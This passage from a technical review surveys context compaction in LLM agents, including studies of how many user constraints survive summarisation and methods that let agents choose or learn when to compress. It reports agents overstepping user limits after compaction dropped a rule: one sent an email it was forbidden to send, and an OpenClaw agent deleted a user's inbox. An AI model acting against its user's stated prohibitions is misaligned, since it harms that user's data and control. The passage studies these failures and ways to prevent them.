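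The table shows the percentage of constraints retained. "Pi", the prompt OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's default prompt does not.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
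| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The average is 17%, but it falls to about 6% without the two GPT-5.4-mini rows. Those rows also come from a harder test, with histories of 220,000 tokens and 300 cases per setting, so they probably understate the stronger model's advantage.

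The two methods that don't write summaries were almost certain to score zero. Keeping only the last five turns discards the first message by design. LLMLingua-2 had to compress 100,000 tokens to 500, or 200-fold, while its paper reports tests at about three- to fivefold. With its default settings, it would have kept more than 10,000 tokens and perhaps a few constraints.

The chat column is less realistic than the others. A summariser that reads 128 joined conversations could reasonably treat an instruction in the first one as part of a topic that ended long ago, even one worded "For the rest of this session". But the research histories reach 100,000 tokens without being joined, and the best open-weight compactor still kept only a fifth of the constraints in them.

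Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, along with the histories of coding agents working on those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping the last five turns retained 17.5% this time, because the agents sometimes restated a constraint while working.

Stronger summarisers preserve more of the user's instructions in real sessions. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints from what users had said in 44 Claude Code sessions that contained a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them, but descriptions of the product, of which only 6% were lost, raise that figure. The summaries lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, the two categories closest to side constraints. Users of current coding agents can therefore expect to lose perhaps one such instruction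 in three at a compaction. That is far better than CONPACT's average, but still bad if the lost instruction is "don't touch the live database".

### Retention and compliance

Retention means that the compacted text still contains the constraint. Compliance means that the agent obeys it. CONPACT measures compliance by asking a model, usually gpt-oss-120b, a question with one answer that respects the constraint and one that breaks it. A model that never saw the constraint picks the right answer about half the time, so Wang and colleagues correct for this:

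effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) / (best possible compliance − compliance without the constraint)

For gpt-oss-120b's Pi summaries of the tool-use histories, compliance was 60.7% after compaction and 46.1% without the constraint. The best possible compliance, measured with the constraint right after the summary and just before the question, was 98.4%. Effective retention was therefore 28% (14.6 of a possible 52.3 percentage points), although 36% of the summaries contained the constraint.

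Some of the shortfall occurs even without compaction. Given the full history, with the constraint at the start, gpt-oss-120b complied only 65.1% of the time, four points more than after compaction. Compaction helped Qwen3-30B, which complied 45.7% of the time with the full history and 59.8% with a summary, presumably because a rule in a short summary is easier to follow than one 100,000 tokens back.

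Multiple-choice tests may understate the damage, since the compliant answer is among the options the model sees. Wang and colleagues also let the model write freely and call tools on the six constraints where this was possible. Compliance fell from 73.4% with the full history to 31.8% after compaction, slightly above the 27.8% of a model that never had the constraint. In one case, the model sent an email after the user had told it never to send emails on their behalf.

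Whether compaction kept the constraints from GitHub had little to do with whether the model followed them. LLMLingua-2 kept 0.8% of them and the model complied in 80.2% of cases, while the best compactor kept 28.6% and the model complied in 83.3%. Many of these constraints may ask for what a sensible agent would do anyway.

A model can also stop following an instruction that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 of a conversation and 33% at turn 16. It never stopped following instructions to include something in every reply, perhaps because its earlier replies served as reminders. Obeying a prohibition such as "Don't act until I tell you to" leaves no such reminder in the conversation.

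### Why short histories keep more

Retention reached about 90% when the tool-use histories were 10,000 tokens long, compared with at most 36% for the same open-weight compactors at 100,000 tokens. One reason is that the summary hardly grows with the history. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 672 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 857 for a 100,000-token one, so it had to summarize ten times as much material, along with the one-line instruction, in almost the same space.

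The distance between the instruction and the request for a summary also seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues halved the histories to 50,000 tokens, retention with the Pi prompt rose from 36% to 59% for constraints at the start and from 57% to 70% for those in the middle, but only from 80% to 81% for those in the latest user message. If competition for space were the only cause, retention of constraints in the latest message should have improved too.

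Compacting earlier may not solve the problem, because it means compacting more often, and the losses compound as in MemGPT's recursive summary. Ten compactions that each keep 90% of instructions would keep 35% overall, about the same as one compaction at 100,000 tokens. This comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues tested only single compactions, and an instruction that survives one compaction may be more likely to survive the next.

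Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive compaction by repeating it or calling it important. With the Pi prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%. Repeating the constraint helped up to about ten repetitions, and hardly at all beyond 30.

### Keeping the constraints out of the summary

A better summary prompt prevents part of the loss. Telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention on the chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

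Wang and colleagues got much better results by not relying on the summariser to preserve user instructions. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. When it finds one, the program adds a one-sentence version to a separate list, then appends the whole list to the summary at compaction. The lists retained between 90% and 95% of the constraints in the three settings, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

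This takes little computation because the extractor reads only what the user wrote. That took 0.03 seconds for a research history with a single request and at most 13 seconds for a long chat. The list changes the prompt only at compaction, when the program loses the cached history anyway.

The extractor's mistakes are a larger problem. Wang and colleagues give no figure for how often it stores an instruction meant for one task only. As they describe it, the program adds to the list but never removes anything, so "don't act until I tell you to" could stay there after the user has said to go ahead. It doesn't store rules that arrive through a tool, such as a policy document that the agent opens. Retention was lowest, at 83% in chats, for constraints on what the agent may do, including those that protect an inbox. The tests used 15 constraints that the researchers wrote, and these refer explicitly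 to the rest of the session, which suits the extractor's criterion well.

Chen tried a simpler version, in which the program already has the rule stored and reinserts it after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%. The inbox agent still deleted emails in 13% of sessions after a similar reminder, probably because it had to follow the rule over many steps, whereas Chen's agents faced a single request.

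Deployed agents have a manual form of the same remedy. Claude Code re-reads the instruction file in a project's main folder after every compaction, and Anthropic advises users to move instructions given only in conversation into that file. Anthropic also warns that the model may not follow the file strictly. For anything that must happen, it recommends a hook, a command that the program runs regardless of what the model decides. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue's agent afterwards wrote her rule into a memory file that survives compaction. In VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, an OpenClaw maintainer also advises keeping instructions in files, but adds that real safety needs permission gates. A gate on the delete tool would have prevented all 30 violations in the inbox experiment, whatever the summary contained.

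All of these repairs still trigger compaction at a fixed token count. They work because the fault lies in what the summary contains. Better timing could hardly have helped in Yue's case, because her instruction applied until she gave the go-ahead, and the agent could not safely forget it at any point in the session. Compacting between two batches of email would have done the same harm if the summary had left the instruction out.

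## Letting the agent choose the moment by prompting

An agent might notice that it has just finished a subtask, which a token count can't show. In proactive compaction, the agent chooses when to compress its history, before a limit forces it to. The simplest way to do this without training is to give an existing model a compression tool and explain in the prompt when to use it.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, released such a tool in March 2026. LangChain's *Autonomous context compression* (2026) advises compressing when the user moves on to a new task, after drawing a conclusion from a lot of reading, or before starting a long piece of work, but not in the middle of a complex refactor. The agents seldom used the tool, and LangChain didn't see them use it at all on Terminal-Bench 2.

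### How SelfCompact works

SelfCompact, introduced by Li, Zhang and colleagues in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (June 2026), adds a checklist to the tool and works with unmodified models. Under this checklist, which they call a rubric, the model should compress when it has resolved a subtask and hold off in the middle of a derivation.

The program runs a loop around the agent:

1. At regular intervals, the program appends the rubric to the history, and the model answers its questions. Each "yes" needs evidence from the history.
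2. If the answers meet a set condition, the program asks the same model for a summary and restarts it from the original task and that summary.
3. Otherwise, the program deletes the rubric and the answers, and the agent carries on from an unchanged history.

The rubric and the summary request go at the end of the history, so they don't break the prompt cache. A check costs about as much as one more agent call with a very short answer.

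The conditions differ by task. In search, the program compresses only if all four of these hold:

- The latest step is complete, for example a tool call whose result has arrived.
- Three to five facts, each with a quotation, cover everything the agent will need.
- The agent has learned something since the last compression.
- The agent isn't stuck, which would mean that three of its last four searches found nothing new.

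In mathematics, the program compresses if the model has stated a final answer, or if the last two rounds added nothing new but the model can write down an exact next step. Being stuck can therefore be a reason to compress in mathematics, whereas in search it is a reason to wait. Someone has to work out such conditions for each kind of task. The program still decides when to ask, and the model only judges the state of its work.

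### A summary at the wrong moment

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a BrowseComp question whose answer is "Medusa mushroom". The agent has to link a mushroom of the genus *Agaricus*, named in 1983, with the 1981 film *Clash of the Titans* and the creatures Ray Harryhausen made for it. Without compression, the agent used up its budget without answering. With a summary after every two rounds of searching, one summary dropped facts the agent had already verified, and the agent guessed "Morel Mushroom". SelfCompact summarised just after the agent verified each fact, so the agent kept all four facts and answered correctly.

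The scheduled summary was badly timed, but it was also a bad summary, since a good one would have kept verified facts whenever it ran. In their summary prompt for search, Li and colleagues tell the model to leave out anything uncertain or unconfirmed. This may make timing matter more than it has to, because most of the promising leads are still unconfirmed halfway through a search.

### Mathematics at matched tokens

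Li and colleagues tested four small Qwen models on three sets of competition problems, sampling 16 answers per problem. Without compression, each model got one round of 16,384 tokens. On the fixed schedule, the model summarised after every round and continued until it had used about as many tokens as with SelfCompact. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the average number of tokens written per problem in brackets.

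| Model | No compaction | Fixed schedule | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.7 (16k) | 41.5 (44k) | 45.1 (48k) |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.6 (16k) | 54.9 (26k) | 56.4 (29k) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 21.9 (16k) | 30.7 (64k) | 33.8 (67k) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.5 (16k) | 40.1 (90k) | 47.3 (93k) |

The largest gain was for Qwen3.5-9B on problems from the February 2026 round of HMMT, a student competition. It scored 34.2% without compaction, 44.9% on the fixed schedule and 52.3% with the rubric. The paper's headline figure is the 18-point gain over no compaction, but much of that gain comes from extra work, since the uncompacted model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The fair comparison is with the fixed schedule, where the gain was 7.4 points. Averaged over the three problem sets, this gain was between 1.5 and 7.2 points.

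Both methods can act only at the end of a round, so this experiment tests the choice of whether to summarise at a given point more than the choice of when to do it. Summaries are also used differently here than in an agent's history. After each one, the prompt presents the earlier work as a previous attempt that may be wrong and asks the model to improve on it, for example by checking it or trying another approach. SelfCompact in effect chooses when to make another attempt, much as Reflexion does.

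### What perfect judgement would be worth

Li and colleagues measured the damage from scheduled summaries by tracking Qwen3-4B's answers on IMO-AnswerBench, one of the three sets. The answer changed between right and wrong 2,495 times after a summary. In 1,486 cases a wrong answer became right, and in 1,009 (40%) a right answer became wrong. They calculated that accuracy would rise from 41.4% to 52.9% if an oracle skipped every summary that came when the current answer was already right. SelfCompact achieved about a third of that gain, reaching 45.5%.

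The oracle has to know the correct answer, which is the same help that Huang and colleagues objected to in Reflexion's question-answering tests. The 11.5 points therefore measure the value of knowing whether an answer is right, and an agent that knew this could stop instead of compressing. Some of the 1,009 losses probably also come from chance variation between attempts rather than from anything the summary left out.

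### Search agents

In the search tests, which are closer to ordinary agent work, Li and colleagues ran three open-weight models on 150 questions from each of three benchmarks. The fixed schedule summarised whenever the prompt reached 30% of the context window, and a simpler rule kept only the last three turns when the prompt reached the same threshold. The table shows average accuracy in percent and cost per question in dollars.

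| Model | No compaction | Last three turns | Fixed schedule | SelfCompact | Cost, no compaction | Cost, fixed | Cost, SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6 | 41.2 | 41.5 | 46.4 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 63.9 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 59.2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

SelfCompact beat the fixed schedule by 4.5 to 4.9 points on average, with a larger advantage on the questions that had taken the uncompacted agent the most work. It cost about half as much as running without compaction. Compared with the fixed schedule, it cost a third more with MiniMax-M2.5, 40% more with GLM-4.7-Flash, and slightly less with MiMo-V2-Flash. The costs in the table therefore don't support the abstract's claim that SelfCompact matches or beats fixed schedules at a fraction of their cost.

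The two methods also differ in how often they summarise. SelfCompact's settings let the agent trigger at most one summary per run, while the fixed schedule summarised four times in each of the three runs that Li and colleagues describe in detail. Satish and colleagues found that solve rates rose as compactions became rarer, so some of SelfCompact's advantage may come from compacting less often rather than from better timing.

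In one of those runs, the agent had to identify a musician from clues about his career and then name the band he formed. On the fixed schedule, each summary carried forward the same list of rejected names, and the agent kept returning to them until it ran out of searches. SelfCompact summarised once, at turn 41. Its summary kept the clues and dropped the names, after which the agent tried David Coverdale and correctly answered Whitesnake. The rubric warns the model against compressing when that would lose a list of dead ends, but in this run losing the list seems to have helped.

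The published settings are also inconsistent. They force a summary at 30% of the window, which is 38,400 tokens for GLM-4.7-Flash, but don't let the rubric trigger one below 40,000, so the rubric could never choose when that model summarises. Yet Li and colleagues report that all three models usually summarised before the 30% mark, and in the Whitesnake run the prompt grew to 118,600 tokens, twice the forced limit for MiniMax-M2.5. The accuracy gains may well be real, but it isn't clear which rule produced them.

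SelfCompact has done less well in other researchers' tests. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, measured a score of 31.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.4% with the full history and 28.8% with a fixed threshold. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, ran it on 40 mixed office, coding, security and web tasks. It scored 65.9 and used 17% fewer tokens than the agent with no compression, which scored 67.5. A summary every five steps scored 70.2 but used 26% more tokens than no compression, and a summary every three steps scored 60.5. With 40 tasks, only the larger differences mean much.

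### Focus: choosing the moment under orders

Verma's *Active Context Compression*, from January 2026, tests a similar idea on coding. Its agent, Focus, has two extra tools. It calls the first to declare what it is about to investigate, which marks a checkpoint. When it has finished, it calls the second and writes down what it tried, what it learned and the outcome. The program adds this note to a "Knowledge" block at the top of the context and deletes everything since the checkpoint.

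Verma ran Focus with Claude Haiku 4.5 on five GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite, chosen because they seemed likely to need a lot of exploration. Focus used 11.5 million tokens, 22.7% fewer than the 14.9 million used by the same agent without the tools, and both solved the same three issues. Focus saved 18% to 57% on four of the issues but used 110% more tokens on the fifth, where it made 136 calls instead of 63. Verma found that compression had sometimes discarded useful context on that issue, so the agent had to explore again.

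Five tasks are too few to show that accuracy is unaffected. Verma also reports tokens but not costs, and the difference could be large because each new note changes the prompt near its start, which invalidates most of the cache. Focus added a note six times per task on average.

The prompt for Focus requires the agent to always compress after 10 to 15 tool calls, and the program sends a reminder after 15 calls without a compression. The agent therefore follows a loose schedule, although Verma writes that it has "full autonomy" over when to compress and that no external timer forces it. With an earlier, gentler prompt, Focus compressed about twice per task and saved 6% of the tokens, but it solved 60% of the tasks, against 80% for the agent without it. Verma credits the stricter prompt with closing this gap, but Focus solved 60% under both prompts. The gap closed because the agent without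 Focus dropped from 80% to 60%.

### The tool without the checklist

Li and colleagues also tested their tool without the rubric, so that the model could summarise whenever it liked. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 41.0% on the search benchmarks, compared with 46.4% with the rubric and 41.5% on the fixed schedule. Qwen3-4B scored 40.9% on IMO-AnswerBench, compared with 45.5% with the rubric and 41.4% on the fixed schedule. In both cases, letting the model choose freely was no better than summarising on a fixed schedule. Some models called the tool at unhelpful moments, and others hardly called it at all.

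Li and colleagues suspected that the strongest closed models might not need a rubric. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested this in October on seven newer models. Each model had the same two context tools and one paragraph of advice that recommended compacting at task boundaries. The sessions ran for more than 100 turns and mixed coding exercises with scientific programming problems, as if one user had brought many jobs to the same chat.

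Claude Opus 5.5 compacted three or four times per session, always between two exercises or problems. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra compacted about every ten turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 compacted in one of three sessions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never did. Savings depended as much on token prices as on behaviour. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both kept their contexts small. This roughly halved the bill for Astra, whose cached tokens cost a tenth of the fresh price, but saved almost nothing for Fable, whose cached tokens cost a fortieth.

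So at least one model can find task boundaries without a checklist. It is less clear whether this beats a threshold. Opus 5.5 cost 34% less in this setup than in Claude Code with a 200,000-token window, and solved about as many problems. But it compacted at 50,000 to 80,000 tokens, while Claude Code waited until about 168,000, and Busch and colleagues didn't test a threshold at the lower level. Sol cost 16% more in this setup than in Codex, and in a 212-turn session it cost $26.29 against $12.14, mainly because it wrote very long summaries. The threshold-based programs lost only one of the facts planted in the sessions, so there was almost no room for better timing to improve the scores.

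Devoto and colleagues at NVIDIA published a more direct comparison in November. In one version, the program summarised the context when it reached 80% of a token budget and kept the ten latest events. In the other, the model chose when and what to compact. It could see how full its context was and was told to consider compacting only from 85%. On 90 questions about US federal finances with a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% under the program's rule and 56% when it managed its own context. The gains shrank as the budget grew and varied by model. Opus 5.5 compacted in only 4% of tasks and, at small budgets, did worse than it did under the rule.

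The 85% instruction led most models to compact close to the program's 80% threshold, so timing probably explains little of Sol's gain. Sol could choose which events to replace, and it went back to the archive after 19% of its compactions. The program's rule may also have done worse at this budget because ten recent events full of long documents take up much of the 32,000 tokens.

Devoto and colleagues then removed the 85% instruction, leaving the timing to the models. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 first compacted when the context was 29% full, instead of 84%. With 256,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro first compacted at 40% instead of 83%. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, both models scored about 8 points lower than with the program's rule. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change in accuracy, although Opus 5.5 went from almost never compacting to compacting early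 and often.

Devoto and colleagues call this early compaction "context anxiety", a term they take from *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), which studied a related failure. That study gave six models a puzzle they had enough tokens to solve, and some gave up because they expected to run out. In responses that expressed this worry, the models overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24%, while in the others they underestimated by 19%.

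*Context Language Models* (2026) lets existing models edit their context as if it were a file. This gave 11.4% higher accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus than the best earlier strategies, with 21.5% less computation. The wording of the instructions can matter a great deal. Automatically refining the instructions raised accuracy on one context-management task by up to 35.9 points.

### Showing the agent its own context

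Timing may be erratic partly because a model can't tell how much context it is using. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, asked four models to estimate the size of their own context in the middle of real tasks. The median error was between 43% and 84% of the true size. When the program printed the token counts in the prompt, the error unsurprisingly fell to zero. Without these counts, a model is guessing when it tries to follow an instruction like "compact at 85%".

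VISTA gives the agent a dashboard that shows the remaining context budget and lists each block of the context with its size, age and archive status. The paper calls this sense of its own state proprioception, after the body's sense of its own position. The agent can replace any block with a short note, while the program keeps an exact copy of the original that the agent can read back. If the context exceeds the budget, the program blocks all other tools until the agent has made room, so VISTA also has a forced trigger.

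The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash on LOCA-Bench, which has 75 long workflow tasks such as sorting email, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

| Method | LOCA-Bench | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, cut only at the limit | 22.7 | 39.3 |
| Fixed rule archives, agent can recover | 44.0 | 45.3 |
| Agent archives and recovers, no dashboard | 37.3 | 50.0 |
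| Agent archives and recovers, with dashboard (VISTA) | 50.7 | 58.0 |

The dashboard helped on both benchmarks. On LOCA-Bench, it cut the number of times the agent archived text from 255 to 69 and raised the number of times it recovered archived text from 57 to 105. The case for letting the agent choose when to archive is weaker on LOCA-Bench, where VISTA completed only five more tasks than the fixed rule, and the agent without a dashboard completed five fewer. Most of the improvement there comes from the recoverable archive. On BrowseComp-Plus, VISTA beat the rule by 19 questions, which is less likely to be luck.

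The dashboard shows how much context each block uses, but not whether the agent will need that block again. Xu and colleagues argue that capable models can judge this once they can see how much each block uses. They also reran an earlier method, apparently Focus, under the name "Active Context Compression". With no dashboard and no way to recover text, it solved 36.0% of LOCA-Bench tasks, better than keeping the full history but well below the fixed rule with an archive.

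### Signals inside the model

Even if a model rarely calls the tool at the right time, its hidden state, the list of numbers it computes before producing the next token, may contain the information needed to do so. To test this, Wang, Yao and colleagues collected 72,912 decision points from agent runs on 600 questions and had another language model label the points where the agent ought to compress. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the hidden state of Qwen3.5-9B just before each action.

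The probe reached an AUROC of 0.831. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "compress" point ranks above a randomly chosen "don't compress" point, and guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only context length and number of turns reached 0.751. The hidden state therefore holds information about the state of the task that these two measures miss, though they are already fairly predictive. The gap was wider for predicting when the agent would need old evidence again, where the probe reached 0.765 and the classifier 0.552.

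The labels record a language model's judgment of when to compress, so they don't measure whether compressing at those points helped. The result also doesn't show that the agent uses this information when it chooses its own actions, and Wang and colleagues make only a predictive claim, not a causal one.

To use this signal, they built a controller in which Qwen3.5-9B reads the recent context and triggers compression for an agent that may run on a different model. On 260 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the controller cut token use by 73% and barely changed the average score, which went from 69.9 to 69.4. The controller also retrieves old summaries when they match the current step, and in a separate test, removing this retrieval lowered the score from 70.0 to 63.7. They didn't test the controller with a token threshold in place of its probe, so the results don't show how much the probe adds.

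*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The study reused the 590 AppWorld compactions from the TRACE experiments. In 344 of them, the agent made more failed or repeated calls over its next three actions when it worked from the summary than when it kept its context. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to predict these cases from the agent's history before the compaction, such as the functions it had called and its latest tool outputs.

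The best predictor reached an AUROC of 0.66. Skipping the 16% of compactions that a simpler predictor rated riskiest avoided 21% of the harmful ones, compared with 16% for skipping the same number at random. Even a second set of runs from the same compaction predicted the harm with an AUROC of only 0.72, so much of the measured harm is noise, partly because each context had only three to five runs.

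A program triggered all of these compactions, so the study doesn't test an agent's own choices. The public records also leave out the order of the agent's actions and the text of the summaries. An agent can see both when it decides, and with hidden states as well it might do better. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that an agent's first compaction tended to do more harm than later ones. A program could take this into account without prompting the model.

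## Training agents to manage their own context

When given a compaction tool, many models rarely call it or call it at unhelpful moments, so several groups have trained models to use one. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example runs, while reinforcement learning has it attempt tasks and makes its behavior in the successful attempts more likely. Either method can change when an agent compacts, what it writes in the summary and how it works afterwards, so a higher score after training doesn't show that better timing caused the gain.

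### Inserting compactions into finished runs

Liu and colleagues made the training examples for *Context as a Tool* by editing finished runs. An ordinary coding agent first worked through a set of tasks with the context tool switched off. A program then searched each run for good places to compact, such as the end of a subtask. At each place, a model summarised everything except the task description and the latest few steps, and the program inserted a call to the context tool with that summary as its result. The agent's other actions stayed the same. Liu and colleagues dropped runs that failed the task or compacted often for little benefit.

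SWE-Compressor is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fine-tuned on 20,000 agent runs, which averaged 87 steps and 4.2 compactions. A typical compaction cut the context from about 15,600 tokens to 4,700. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Compressor solved 57.6% of tasks. An agent that summarised at a token threshold solved 53.8%, and one with no compaction, whose run ended when its window was full, solved 49.8%.

The two baselines learned from a different set of 20,000 runs, which contained no compactions, so the 3.8-point lead over the threshold combines the effects of the trigger and the training data. Another experiment partly separates these effects, though its scores for the same agents differ slightly. All four agents below could take up to 500 steps.

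| Agent | Training runs | Solved (%) | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | Ordinary | 48.8 | 2.54 |
| Token threshold | Ordinary | 53.8 | 5.18 |
| Context tool | Ordinary | 55.0 | 5.07 |
| Context tool | With compactions | 57.8 | 2.75 |

With the same training, replacing the threshold with the tool raised the score by 1.2 points, or six tasks out of 500. Training on runs with compactions added another 2.8 points and almost halved the token count. With a limit of 150 steps, SWE-Compressor scored only 0.6 points higher than the threshold agent, so most of the benefit came in long runs.

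The editing method can teach a model to continue as if it still remembered what it had just discarded. In the original run, the agent took the action after each inserted call with its full history in view. It might edit a function that it had read twenty steps earlier, even though the inserted summary leaves out the function's text.

### Correcting the agent while it works

AutoCompact, published in October 2026, avoids this by correcting runs in progress. Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen3-Coder-30B, which hardly ever called the compaction tool even when the prompt spelled out rules for it. While this model worked on 379 coding tasks, a stronger one, GPT-5.5-Codex, acted as a judge. The judge saw only the history up to the current step. When it found a fault, it wrote a replacement, and the program ran the replacement instead of the original. It corrected three things:

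- **The moment.** If the agent had found the bug but started another search, the judge replaced the search with a compaction.
- **The summary.** If the summary left out the file to edit, for example, the judge put it back.
- **The next actions.** If the agent repeated a search whose result was already in the summary, the judge replaced it with the planned edit.

The agent then carried on from the corrected step, so the training runs show a model working from the summary it had. Zhang and colleagues kept 1,052 runs for fine-tuning. Of these, 53% taught the model to write the summary, 24% to choose when to write it and 23% to act afterwards.

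In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model tried each task eight times, and an attempt earned a reward only if its final patch passed the tests. Training compared each attempt with the others in its group and applied the same signal to everything the model wrote, including the code, the decision to compact and the summary. Nothing rewarded compaction itself, yet the share of tasks in which the model compacted rose from 44.3% after fine-tuning to 58.5%. By a keyword check, the share of summaries with no concrete next step fell from 8.2% to 2.2%.

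A keyword check can't verify that the next step makes sense. On one Django issue, the model trained only with fine-tuning wrote a summary that listed an unresolved syntax error but proposed finishing, and the run failed with a syntax error. After reinforcement learning, the model's summary for the same issue recorded that the edits were complete and proposed testing them, and the patch passed.

### Six methods on one base model

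Zhang and colleagues compared AutoCompact with earlier methods on the same base model and agent program. One earlier method, CompactionRL (Li, Hou and colleagues, July 2026), always compacts when the context is nearly full and uses reinforcement learning to improve both the agent's work and its summaries. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. SWE-PolyBench Verified is a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages.

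| Method | Trigger | Training | Context limit (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | None | None | 256,000 | 30.4 | 19.5 |
| Fixed threshold | Token count | None | 16,000 | 28.8 | 18.6 |
| SWE-Compressor | Agent | Fine-tuning | 256,000 | 31.0 | 20.1 |
| SelfCompact | Agent, with a checklist | None | 256,000 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| CompactionRL | Token count | Reinforcement learning | 16,000 | 32.7 | 19.8 |
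| AutoCompact, fine-tuned only | Agent | Fine-tuning | 256,000 | 32.2 | 21.7 |
| AutoCompact | Agent | Both | 256,000 | 39.6 | 24.5 |

AutoCompact beat an agent that kept its full history by almost seven points on SWE-bench Verified, but most of that lead came from reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning alone, it solved only about nine more of the 500 tasks.

CompactionRL compacts at a fixed token threshold, yet on SWE-bench Verified it narrowly beat two agents that choose when to compact, SWE-Compressor by 1.7 points and SelfCompact by 1.0 point. On SWE-PolyBench Verified, the order reversed. CompactionRL was at a disadvantage, however, because its limit was 16,000 tokens, at which the untrained threshold agent did worse than the full history. The other two had 256,000 tokens and never hit a forced compaction. The comparison does not include CompactionRL with a higher threshold.

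SWE-Compressor was probably also weaker in this comparison than in its original form, because Zhang and colleagues trained it on about a thousand runs instead of 20,000 to roughly match the number used for AutoCompact.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the program around the model. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 30.4% of tasks here with its full history, but *SWE-MeM* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 51.6% in another agent program, OpenHands. That difference is larger than any effect of compaction in the table.

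Reinforcement learning on coding tasks also makes a model better at coding, and the table has no row for a model trained this way without compaction. In Li and colleagues' experiments, such training raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 47.3% to 52.5% on a 200-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, with no compaction in training or testing. Some of AutoCompact's gain must come from this improvement in coding.

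Zhang and colleagues reran the trained AutoCompact model but ignored its compaction calls, so it kept its full history. With a budget of $0.10 per task, the model's solve rate was 19.9 points higher with compaction than without. With $4.00, the difference was 1.9 points. If the difference stays about that size without a budget, roughly seven of the 9.2 points that AutoCompact gained over the base model come from better coding, and about two from compaction.

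Compaction helps most on a tight budget because shorter prompts let the agent afford more steps. The experiment charged cached tokens at a fifth of the fresh rate. At a tenth or a fortieth, a long history would cost less, and the gap at the $0.10 budget would probably shrink.

Ignoring the calls compares the model's compactions with no compaction at all, so it doesn't test their timing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compacting by task progress works better than compacting by length, because AutoCompact beat the base model when both had a forced compaction at 16,000 tokens. But only AutoCompact had been trained, so this comparison doesn't isolate timing either. That would require giving the trained model a fixed trigger in place of its own.

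### Training the summary under a fixed trigger

Even with a fixed trigger, the summary can make a large difference. In the CompactionRL paper, Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 55.5% of the 200 tasks with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own and 49.0% with those from Qwen3-30B. The best and worst results differed by 13 tasks, although the agent compacted its context only about once per task.

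CompactionRL therefore trains the agent to write better summaries. The agent compacts its context when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain of its budget (64,000 for this model), at most three times per run, and keeps its last two steps word for word. The final result of the task determines the reward for both the summaries and the rest of the agent's work.

Sharing out that reward takes some care. Each compaction changes the prompt, so the program has to train on the stretches between compactions as separate pieces. If it simply placed the final reward at the end of every piece, a summary from early in the run would look as though it had led directly to success. CompactionRL instead multiplies the credit for each piece by

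(γλ)^N

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in all later pieces, and γλ is a discount just below 1. If γλ were 0.9999, for example, a summary with 10,000 tokens still to come after it would get 37% of the credit. Without this correction, the larger of the two models Li and colleagues trained scored 63.0% instead of 66.4%. The program also averages the training signal over tokens, so that runs with many compactions don't count for more than others. Without that, the score fell to 60.0%, about the same as before training.

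The table shows the results for both models, as the percentage of tasks solved. In every row, the agent could compact during the test.

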